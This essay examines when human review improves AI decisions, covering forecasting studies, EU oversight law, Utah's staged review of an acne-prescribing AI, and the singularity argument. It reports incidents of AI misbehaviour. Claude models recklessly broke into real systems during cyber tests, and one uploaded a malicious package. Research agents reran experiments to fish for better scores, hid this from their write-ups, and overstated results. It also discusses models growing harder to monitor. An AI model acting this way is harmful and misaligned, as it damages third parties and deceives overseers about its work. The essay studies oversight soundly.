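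A system that copies the market price is using the traders' judgement, much of it human, so its score doesn't show how well it would forecast without human traders. But some AI systems seem to find mistakes in market prices. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This case probably isn't typical, because people whose bots do worse have little reason to publicise their losses.

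### Pooling people with bots

Metaculus's spring analysis does not report results for a team that pools Pros with bots, but its scores allow a rough estimate. Under a logarithmic score, the average of two probabilities scores at least as well as the midpoint between their separate scores, and its advantage grows with the difference between the two forecasts. In spring, that midpoint was about 0.6 points below the Pros' score. The published interval implies that the teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points on a question, which would put the average roughly 0.4 to 0.8 points above the midpoint. An equal average would therefore have scored about the same as the Pros, because the two teams' forecasts were too similar for pooling to help much.

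Two other tests had more encouraging results. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes experimental markets on whether published findings would hold up when researchers repeated the studies. Markets where people and bots traded together matched or beat human-only and bot-only markets in overall accuracy. The results varied by discipline, and the experiments covered a small number of studies.

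*AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an AI system that was less accurate than the consensus on prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with the consensus still gave better results than the consensus alone. Because the AI was the less accurate forecaster, the result does not show that people would improve the forecasts of an AI that is more accurate than they are.

### Ranking new ventures

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, studied a task at which AI did much better than people. They asked people and language models to predict which of 30 technology ventures on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The forecasters made their predictions in late 2025, while the ventures were still raising funds, so nobody could look up the results. All the forecasters worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

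Each model compared every venture with every other one twice, and the researchers ranked the ventures by how often the model chose them. They split the same comparisons among 346 managers to produce one combined ranking. Three MBA-trained investors each ranked all 30 ventures on camera, without AI or a search engine. The researchers calculated each ranking's correlation with the actual order of funds raised, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random guessing.

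| Ranking | Correlation with the actual order |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the best investor | 0.67 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 |

An equal average of the best investor's ranking and Gemini's scored 0.67, below Gemini's 0.74 alone, so it produced augmentation but not synergy. A weighted average can help where an equal one does harm, but here it would have improved little on Gemini alone. The 0.67 implies a correlation of nearly 0.6 between the two rankings. With that correlation, even the best possible weight on the investor would have raised Gemini's score by less than 0.01, because the investor's ranking largely repeated information already in Gemini's.

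Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person with the final say worsens the judgements of a much better AI. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they combined finished rankings rather than having investors review Gemini's. It also gave people no chance to use knowledge that the AI lacked, such as what they had learned from talking to a founder. With only 30 ventures, Gemini's lead over the best investor was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.063).

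Despite their poor overall ranking, the managers did much better at picking the top ventures. Investors care more about finding the few big successes than about the order of the failures. The managers' top five picks raised 85% as much money as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. The managers' result was in the same range as the leading models'. But a single venture raised about 41% of the actual top five's money, so scores on this measure depend heavily on picking that one.

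### The Polymarket pilot

Averages can hide large differences in how people use AI. For *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) recruited adults in Berkeley, California, to forecast the answers to live questions on the prediction market Polymarket. They worked in teams of three, but each person entered their own forecasts. Some teams had access to one of four language models.

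Ming sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they used it. "Automators" mostly adopted the model's answer, "validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made, and "cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it. The error in the table is the average squared error multiplied by 100, so lower is better. Someone who always answered 50% would score 25.

| Forecaster | People | Error |
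|---|---|---|
| Market price | – | 3.5 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |

The 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.5, slightly lower than that of people without AI but far higher than that of AI alone. But the cyborgs had a lower error than any of the four models, the best of which scored 4.6. Ming suggests that personal qualities explain who succeeds with AI. Among people with AI, those better at seeing other points of view made smaller errors, while general cognitive ability did not predict accuracy.

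If the cyborgs' result held up, it would be a clear example of synergy, but the evidence is very weak. Their advantage over the average of the four models was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Teammates worked together, so the nine cyborgs might represent as few as three independent teams. Anyone who copied Polymarket's price would also have had an error of about 3.5, and the paper describes no check for copying. Ming writes that the cyborgs matched or exceeded the market, although their average error was slightly higher than the market's.

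The other groups' results are puzzling too. The automators' error was almost twice the AI average, although they supposedly adopted the AI's answers. The validators did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. Since Ming did not assign people to a way of working, the cyborgs may have been better forecasters to begin with. Ming presents the study as a pilot and plans a larger one that assigns ways of working where possible.

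### Good Judgment's case for people plus AI

Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the best approach is superforecasters plus AI. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in that answer, just as companies that sell AI forecasts have an interest in the opposite one.

Some of the criticisms of the ForecastBench result in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* are strong. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

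Other parts of the case are weaker. Good Judgment reports that its forecasters gave a 100% chance of an American interest rate cut in September 2025, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and an AI's was below 90% for a time. The cut happened, but a forecast of 100% scores best whenever the event occurs. In July 2026 the company could also cite the Pros' large leads over bots in every Metaculus tournament up to then, but the spring and summer results have since weakened that argument.

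People may still have an advantage on less standard questions. Good Judgment gives the example of new geopolitical situations with little data. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions. But experts interviewed for the article thought AI was still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional forecasts matter for decisions because they estimate what would follow from a choice.

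The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. They think chance limits how accurate anyone can be, and that people are already near that limit. If they are right, people will not fall as far behind AI in forecasting as they have in chess, but combining people with AI would also add little accuracy.

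Good Judgment has called for a new competition in which people and AI would answer questions from real decision-makers and update their forecasts over time. To test the company's own claim, the competition would also need to compare teams that combine superforecasters with AI against the same AI working alone.

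## Responsibility, law and safety as reasons for human review

When an AI is more accurate than people at a task, having a person check its answers may not improve accuracy, and may reduce it. But there can be other reasons to involve people. Someone may have to answer for the decision, the person it affects may want to contest it, and the AI may do harm while pursuing its task. These are good reasons for some human role, but they seldom require a person to check every output.

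### Someone to answer for the decision

*Better together*, an article on fairness and the EU's AI Act, describes human oversight as a way to make people accountable where AI systems have no legal liability. But a company can be held responsible for its product even if no employee checked the item that did harm, so accountability does not by itself require a person to review each case.

The Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians who operated it could not tell that it had malfunctioned, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) treats this as an exception to the pattern the title names, in which the nearest operator takes the blame.

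One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. The control room did not show them the water level directly, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters whose blockage started the accident, but newspaper headlines blamed human error.

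In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking did not work in self-driving mode.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators take unfair blame. The operators also made mistakes. But the cases show why naming a responsible person is not enough for accountability. If a hospital blames a doctor who had neither the information nor the time to catch an error, the people who could have prevented it have less reason to fix the system.

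### A person to appeal to

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that machines make alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. People can still ask for human intervention and contest the result when a contract or their consent allows an automated decision.

Such a right requires a person to look at the decisions that people challenge, which may be a small share of the total. The reviewer in the earlier example fixes 50% of an AI's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers. Suppose the AI decides 10,000 benefit claims and wrongly refuses 200 of them, with no other errors. If the reviewer checks every decision, she corrects 100 wrong refusals but introduces 490 mistakes. If she hears only appeals, and 300 people appeal, including 100 of those wrongly refused, she corrects 50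 wrong refusals and introduces 10 mistakes.

A reviewer with the same skill does better when she hears only appeals than when she reviews every decision, because a third of appealed decisions are wrong, compared with 2% of all decisions. An appeal system can therefore improve accuracy even when reviewing every decision would reduce it.

Its weakness is that it does not help the other 100 people, who were wrongly refused but never appealed. Green (2021) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that many people lack the means or knowledge to use such a right, and that a remedy may come only after the decision has caused harm.

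An appeal may not always need a person to hear it. If a claim failed because of a wrong date of birth, software could correct it. The case for a human is stronger when the decision depends on circumstances that no rule anticipated. Green also cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Those are reasons to offer a human hearing whether or not it changes the result.

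### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has a broader rule on oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives its text as of July 2026. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

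- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- bring it safely to a halt, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop. A human on the loop may be enough if that suits the risks. But for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum systems are exempt from this rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

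Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as education, employment and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules to these dates. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* explains that the delay was meant to give time for technical standards and other support to be ready.

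Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's division of duties between an AI's provider and the organisation using it does not match the causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many cases a doctor must review per hour. Awareness of the bias may also help little, since training did not protect the doctors in the trial with planted errors.

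### Green's case against oversight rules

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He found three approaches to oversight in them and objects to each.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions that machines make alone | 20 | An agency can avoid the rule by adding a token human step |
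| Stress human discretion | 14 | People often override the algorithm in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | None of the documents defines it, and its usual ingredients have worked poorly in tests |

European guidance on the GDPR is meant to close the gap in the first row by requiring that human involvement be more than a "token gesture". But a reviewer with the authority to disagree may still use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges often detained defendants before trial despite an algorithm's recommendation to release them. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as the matches actually were.

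Green then argues that ineffective oversight is worse than none, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. His example is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green sees a contradiction, because there is no reason to use the score if it can't change a sentence, and the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness remain if it can.

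Oversight can also shift blame to people lower in an organisation, as Elish describes. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a poor investigation. Yet the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, which by the chief's own account was wrong 96% of the time.

The evidence for the first step is strong enough that nobody should assume human review will work, but it does not show that review never can. Green mentions a child-protection agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and clinicians in three of the seven datasets described earlier improved on the AI. He also accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but he argues that people usually depart from the advice in the wrong cases. The evidence is therefore mainly against synergy, and an official may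 still do better with an algorithm than without one.

The second step rests on examples. The Wisconsin court would plausibly have rejected COMPAS if it could not have pointed to judges' discretion, but nobody can test this. Agencies might also have adopted the same algorithms without any oversight.

#### What he proposes instead

Green wants agencies to justify the whole arrangement before adopting it, rather than governments simply removing the reviewers. He calls this institutional oversight. An agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm does not violate fundamental rights, that it is reliable enough for the stakes, and that the decision suits a fixed rule. If a decision depends heavily on individual circumstances and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm should do most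 or all of the decision-making, and too much human involvement could make the decisions worse.

Where people and the algorithm would work together, the agency would need evidence that they make better decisions together than people do alone, and that the reviewers can do their job. Green suggests cheap experiments with lay people, then experiments with the professionals who would use the system, and monitoring after adoption. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

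This partly addresses Elish's concern about blame, because it records the leaders' decision before anything goes wrong. It would be slow, though, and an agency that replaced its model every few months would have to repeat at least some of the tests.

### Designing review that works

Green's demand for evidence is compatible with a more hopeful view, in which organisations test different review arrangements and keep those that work. He calls whether review can be improved an open empirical question. He wants researchers to test, for example, requiring people to explain an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This should reduce careless overrides, but it might also discourage justified ones, so an agency would have to measure both effects.

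Aviation is the best precedent. According to The Straits Times, airlines train pilots in how each mode of automation works and how it can fail. Elish describes a crash in which pilots lost control after the autopilot disconnected, but notes that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer overall. Regulators are also starting to give practical advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guide to Article 14 called *Human oversight guideline*. An organisation can use such guidance to decide what to try, but it still has to measure whether its own reviewers catch errors.

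Green gives two reasons to expect limited success from human review. First, agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than their original job. Second, good review cannot fix a system whose purpose is unjust. If a government uses facial recognition to track peaceful protesters, a reviewer who removes every false match makes the tracking more effective.

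### Withdrawing review in stages

Utah is trying an arrangement in which doctors review less of an AI's work as evidence builds up. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history in an app. The AI grades the acne and can choose among eight creams and gels (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026). The pilot is open only to adults with mild or moderate acne and excludes pregnant women and people with weakened immune systems.

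| Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, after it goes out |
| After the 500th | A sample of at least 10%, once a month |

(Becker's Hospital Review reports that the samples will be weekly.)

Unlike ordinary review, the sampling in the later stages does little to protect an individual patient, though the company and the state can use it to check whether the system still works. Suppose the AI makes one dangerous mistake in 1,000 prescriptions. A 10% sample has only a one-in-ten chance of including it, and by then the patient already has the medicine. But if a software update made the AI wrong in 5% of cases, a sample of 100 prescriptions would almost certainly include some of the errors.

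The early stages have limits too. If doctors find no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and if they find none in the first 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That risk may be acceptable for creams whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but not for a heart drug. Nolla's medical adviser says the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

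The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an AI in the state's clinical pilots usually has to reach a set rate of agreement with the reviewing clinicians before it moves to lighter review. Agreement is an imperfect test because doctors who see the AI's recommendation first may accept it too readily, and when a doctor and the AI disagree, the doctor may be wrong. It would be more informative to have doctors judge some cases without seeing the AI's answer and then track the patients' outcomes. Nolla does have to report harm to patients within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

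The state has already tightened one such test. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic's AI renewed existing prescriptions, and doctors stopped checking each renewal in advance after the first 250. The state now requires doctors to check the first 250 renewals for each group of medicines, since success with one type of drug is weak evidence of success with another. It also removed two drugs from the list. The Utah Medical Licensing Board had protested that nobody consulted it about that pilot. Nolla met the board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

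Utah assigns legal responsibility without requiring a person to review every prescription. Each prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, even when no person wrote or saw it. The company must have insurance or funds to cover harm from the AI, it may not broadly disclaim liability, and patients can still sue for malpractice. An injured patient can therefore hold someone responsible. But the physician could become a moral crumple zone if a court or employer blamed her for a prescription she had no chance to check.

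John Whyte of the American Medical Association objects to AI practising alone. He told the Los Angeles Times that it should have to meet very high standards, as people do, and that he doubted it could.

### A licence for clinical AI

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel (JAMA, April 2026), proposes a national version of such standards, in which the United States would license AI systems that treat patients without a clinician reviewing each case. Emanuel later co-wrote the JAMA essay in favour of autonomous AI.

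Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. An AI would first have to score at least as well as the median human candidate on all three parts of the American medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision in a particular clinic, like a newly qualified doctor, while clinicians reviewed a set number of its cases. If it did well, it would get a licence for specified tasks in that setting. For example, it might take patients' histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe. The licence would last one or two years, with continuous monitoring, and the AI would have to refer serious or unfamiliar cases to a person. A new federal office would run the system, paid for by fees from developers.

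The supervised period matters more than the exams. Language models that did well on written scenarios were much less useful to members of the public, so a high exam score is weak evidence of good care. A licence tied to one setting deals with part of this problem, but it would have trouble keeping up with new models. A developer may replace a model several times in two years, and the evidence from the supervised period would apply only to the version clinicians had reviewed.

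The strongest argument for the proposal concerns people who now get no care. If a clinician must check every case, the number of clinicians limits the number of patients who can be treated. Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors, whose patients wait weeks or drive for hours. Without AI alone, these patients may face a long delay, so a review requirement could leave the community worse off even if it slightly improved each decision.

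### Systems that do harm while pursuing a task

The safety argument seems most likely to hold as AI becomes more accurate, because a more capable system can also do more damage. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

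Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they did. These incidents confirm that a capable system can do harm that nobody intended. They do not show that a human reviewer would have prevented the harm, and people made the original configuration mistake.

Green's point about asking people to check a system that outperforms them is weaker here, because a reviewer doesn't have to be better than the AI at hacking to see that it is about to enter a real company's network. She can recognise that nobody authorised the action if she has accurate information about it and enough time.

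A human reviewer can be worth employing even if she misses most harmful actions. Suppose one proposed action in 10,000 would cause $10 million of damage, and she catches 30% of those. She then prevents an average of $300 of damage per action checked. Review is worthwhile if each check costs less than $300, including the cost of delays and of blocking harmless actions.

A human reviewer cannot check everything. If an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day, approving them at five seconds each would take about 14 hours. An organisation could instead require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing software, moving money or deleting records. If there were 20 of these a day, the reviewer could spend five minutes on each and finish in under two hours. Technical limits, such as keeping a test system off the internet, can protect against harm from the other actions. Those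 limits can also fail, as they did in Anthropic's tests, which is a reason to use both limits and human approval.

The 30% is the hardest number to find. A reviewer may go a year without seeing a truly dangerous action, so her ordinary record is almost no evidence of whether she would stop one. Her employer could find out by occasionally giving her harmless test cases that look dangerous, which might also help keep her alert. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so the employer would need to repeat the test with each new model.

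## Whether AI research still needs people, and the singularity claim

A new model can change whether people improve an AI's results, so the pace of new models matters. That pace depends partly on how much AI research people still have to do. Some expect that if AI took over all of it, there would be a *technological singularity*, a hypothetical point after which technological growth moves beyond human control or prediction.

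### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the core idea behind the singularity claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". People often leave out his condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

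The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the singularity could come from machines alone or from people becoming far more intelligent by working closely with computers. To encourage the second route, he suggested letting human–computer teams enter chess tournaments, twelve years before the freestyle event that two amateurs won.

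The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045, when people will have merged with machines. If he is right, comparing AI alone with AI plus human judgement will eventually make no sense, because people and AI will no longer be separate.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that the singularity had already begun, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had started that year. Altman also described progress as one continuous exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. That is a weaker claim than Good's, since exponential growth can still be predictable. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that observers disagree about whether today's AI-assisted research is the start of Good's feedback loop or just people using better tools.

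### The argument and its premises

The modern version of the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will match the best human AI researchers.
2. It will then build AI that is better than itself.
3. The returns to further research will not shrink so fast that progress fades.
4. Computing power, slow experiments and the remaining human work will not hold the process back.
5. Therefore AI will improve faster and faster, until people can no longer predict or control what follows.

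The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only about 41%. In a 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers, 29% thought the intelligence explosion argument was likely to be broadly correct and 50% thought it unlikely. But the survey predates all the AI systems that people now argue about.

### Tests on whole research projects

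The main objection to the first premise is that research takes judgement. A researcher has to choose a question worth asking, notice when an approach has failed and decide what the results mean. Most tests of AI leave these steps out, because the model's task is to improve a score that someone else has chosen.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could take a research question through to a finished paper. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

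The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the researchers' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the graders later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

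Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own approach to the question. That might explain a lukewarm review, but probably not scores this low.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set a narrower task. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on specialised AI chips to invent a better way of training a model. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous assessment, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its write-up reported a gain.

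Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol omitted them from its own. A person therefore had to check every result. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still fell short of it, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

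This test may be harder than it looks, because the human method had already worked. Many human research projects fail, and a researcher with the same budget and one attempt might not have matched that method either.

Epoch AI also tested models on its staff's work, such as planning research projects and analysing data. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models met 65% of the requirements for an employee. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra, one of these models, gave other models too little room to answer. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and Astra presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

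*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious weakness in a system that would have to replace human reviewers as well as researchers.

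People who accept the first premise can reply that these gaps are closing quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long people take, has doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 two forecasters thought the doubling time had fallen to four or four and a half months. But a 50% success rate is a low standard for unsupervised work, and the tasks AI can complete 80% of the time are about a quarter as long.

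### Mathematics and its proof checkers

A better reply comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where AI has produced major research results. One concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each involving up to three true-or-false statements, can all hold at once. Computer scientists had assumed that the worst-case time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of statements, and many other results relied on that assumption.

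*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

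In December, a team of Google DeepMind's AI agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026). Finding out whether they needed him would require running the same agents without guidance.

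The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, credits it to Claude and Levent Alpoge. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and was originally 17.4 million lines long. Reading it at five seconds a line, eight hours a day, would have taken more than eight years. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

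A proof checker is far better than any human reviewer at checking correctness, because it rejects practically every wrong proof and never turns a correct proof into a wrong one. People no longer have to check the steps, but they still have to choose the problem and confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant.

People posed all three of these problems. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, considers people better than AI at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable. This weakness may not limit AI soon, though, because mathematicians have left a long list of important questions for it to work through first.

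AI research has nothing as reliable as a proof checker. A new training method's score varies by chance from run to run, which is how the models in Epoch AI's test could make a useless method look good. And a good score on a small model may not carry over to a large one. AI's success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that it can have original ideas, but weaker evidence that it can do AI research without someone checking the results.

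### Many copies of one researcher

Even if AI matched the best researchers, it might not speed up research much. AI companies already employ many of those researchers, and one more would make little difference. Good avoided this problem by assuming a machine far better than any person, but the first premise is only that AI will match the best researchers.

The usual reply is that a company can copy software, so it could turn one AI as good as a top researcher into ten thousand, limited only by the available computing power. Companies already do something similar with less capable agents. Inc. Russia describes a letter of 30 November 2026 from the heads of the UK AI Security Institute to the prime minister. According to the letter, the average OpenAI researcher manages agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year.

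Running more copies of an AI adds labour more easily than it adds judgement, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose many copies each estimate how well a training method will work, and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, as pairs of different neural networks did in the image experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Averaging an unlimited number of these estimates still leaves 70% of one copy's error variance. If every copy would miss a flaw in an experiment, running a thousand of them will not find it. A few people who make different mistakes could still be useful alongside the copies, even if each was a worse researcher than the AI.

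### Diminishing returns

Easy discoveries tend to come first, so the remaining problems tend to be harder. The AI textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig observe that improvement in a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, speeding up and then levelling off. An intelligence explosion would require AI's research ability to grow faster than the difficulty of the problems.

A simple model shows where the boundary lies. It assumes that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its ability, and that computing power stays fixed. In the model, r is the number of times AI's ability doubles whenever the total research done doubles. Each doubling of ability then takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

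| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

If r is above 1, progress accelerates. If r is below 1, AI keeps improving but more and more slowly, even with no people involved in the research. Fully automating research would therefore not be enough for a singularity.

Taken literally, the first row predicts infinite ability after about 41 months, which is impossible. The engineer Jeff Hawkins objects that computers can only get so big and fast, so self-improvement would only reach the same end point a little sooner. A defender of the argument can accept this and reply that the end point may be far above human ability, so people could lose control long before ability levels off.

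Estimates of r are very uncertain. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, recently studied progress inside Anthropic and observed no strong diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

AI's improvements may also be shallower than people's. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* discusses the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI systems helped with four recent improvements. People's deep contributions include Muon, a training method from original research that cut the record by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Elsewhere, an AI method made part of the protein-prediction program AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human version. Specialists thought it used a similar strategy to the best people but executed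 it better. If AI mainly carries out known strategies better, its progress may slow once it has used up the improvements they offer.

### The limit that people set on speed

The fourth premise is where the singularity argument meets the claim that AI needs people. Suppose people still do a share s of the research at their old speed, while AI does the rest k times as fast. Research that used to take a year now takes s + (1 − s)/k years, so the speed-up is

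1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

This cannot exceed 1/s, however fast the AI becomes. Computer scientists call the rule Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share still human (s) | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is 100 times as fast | Limit (1/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
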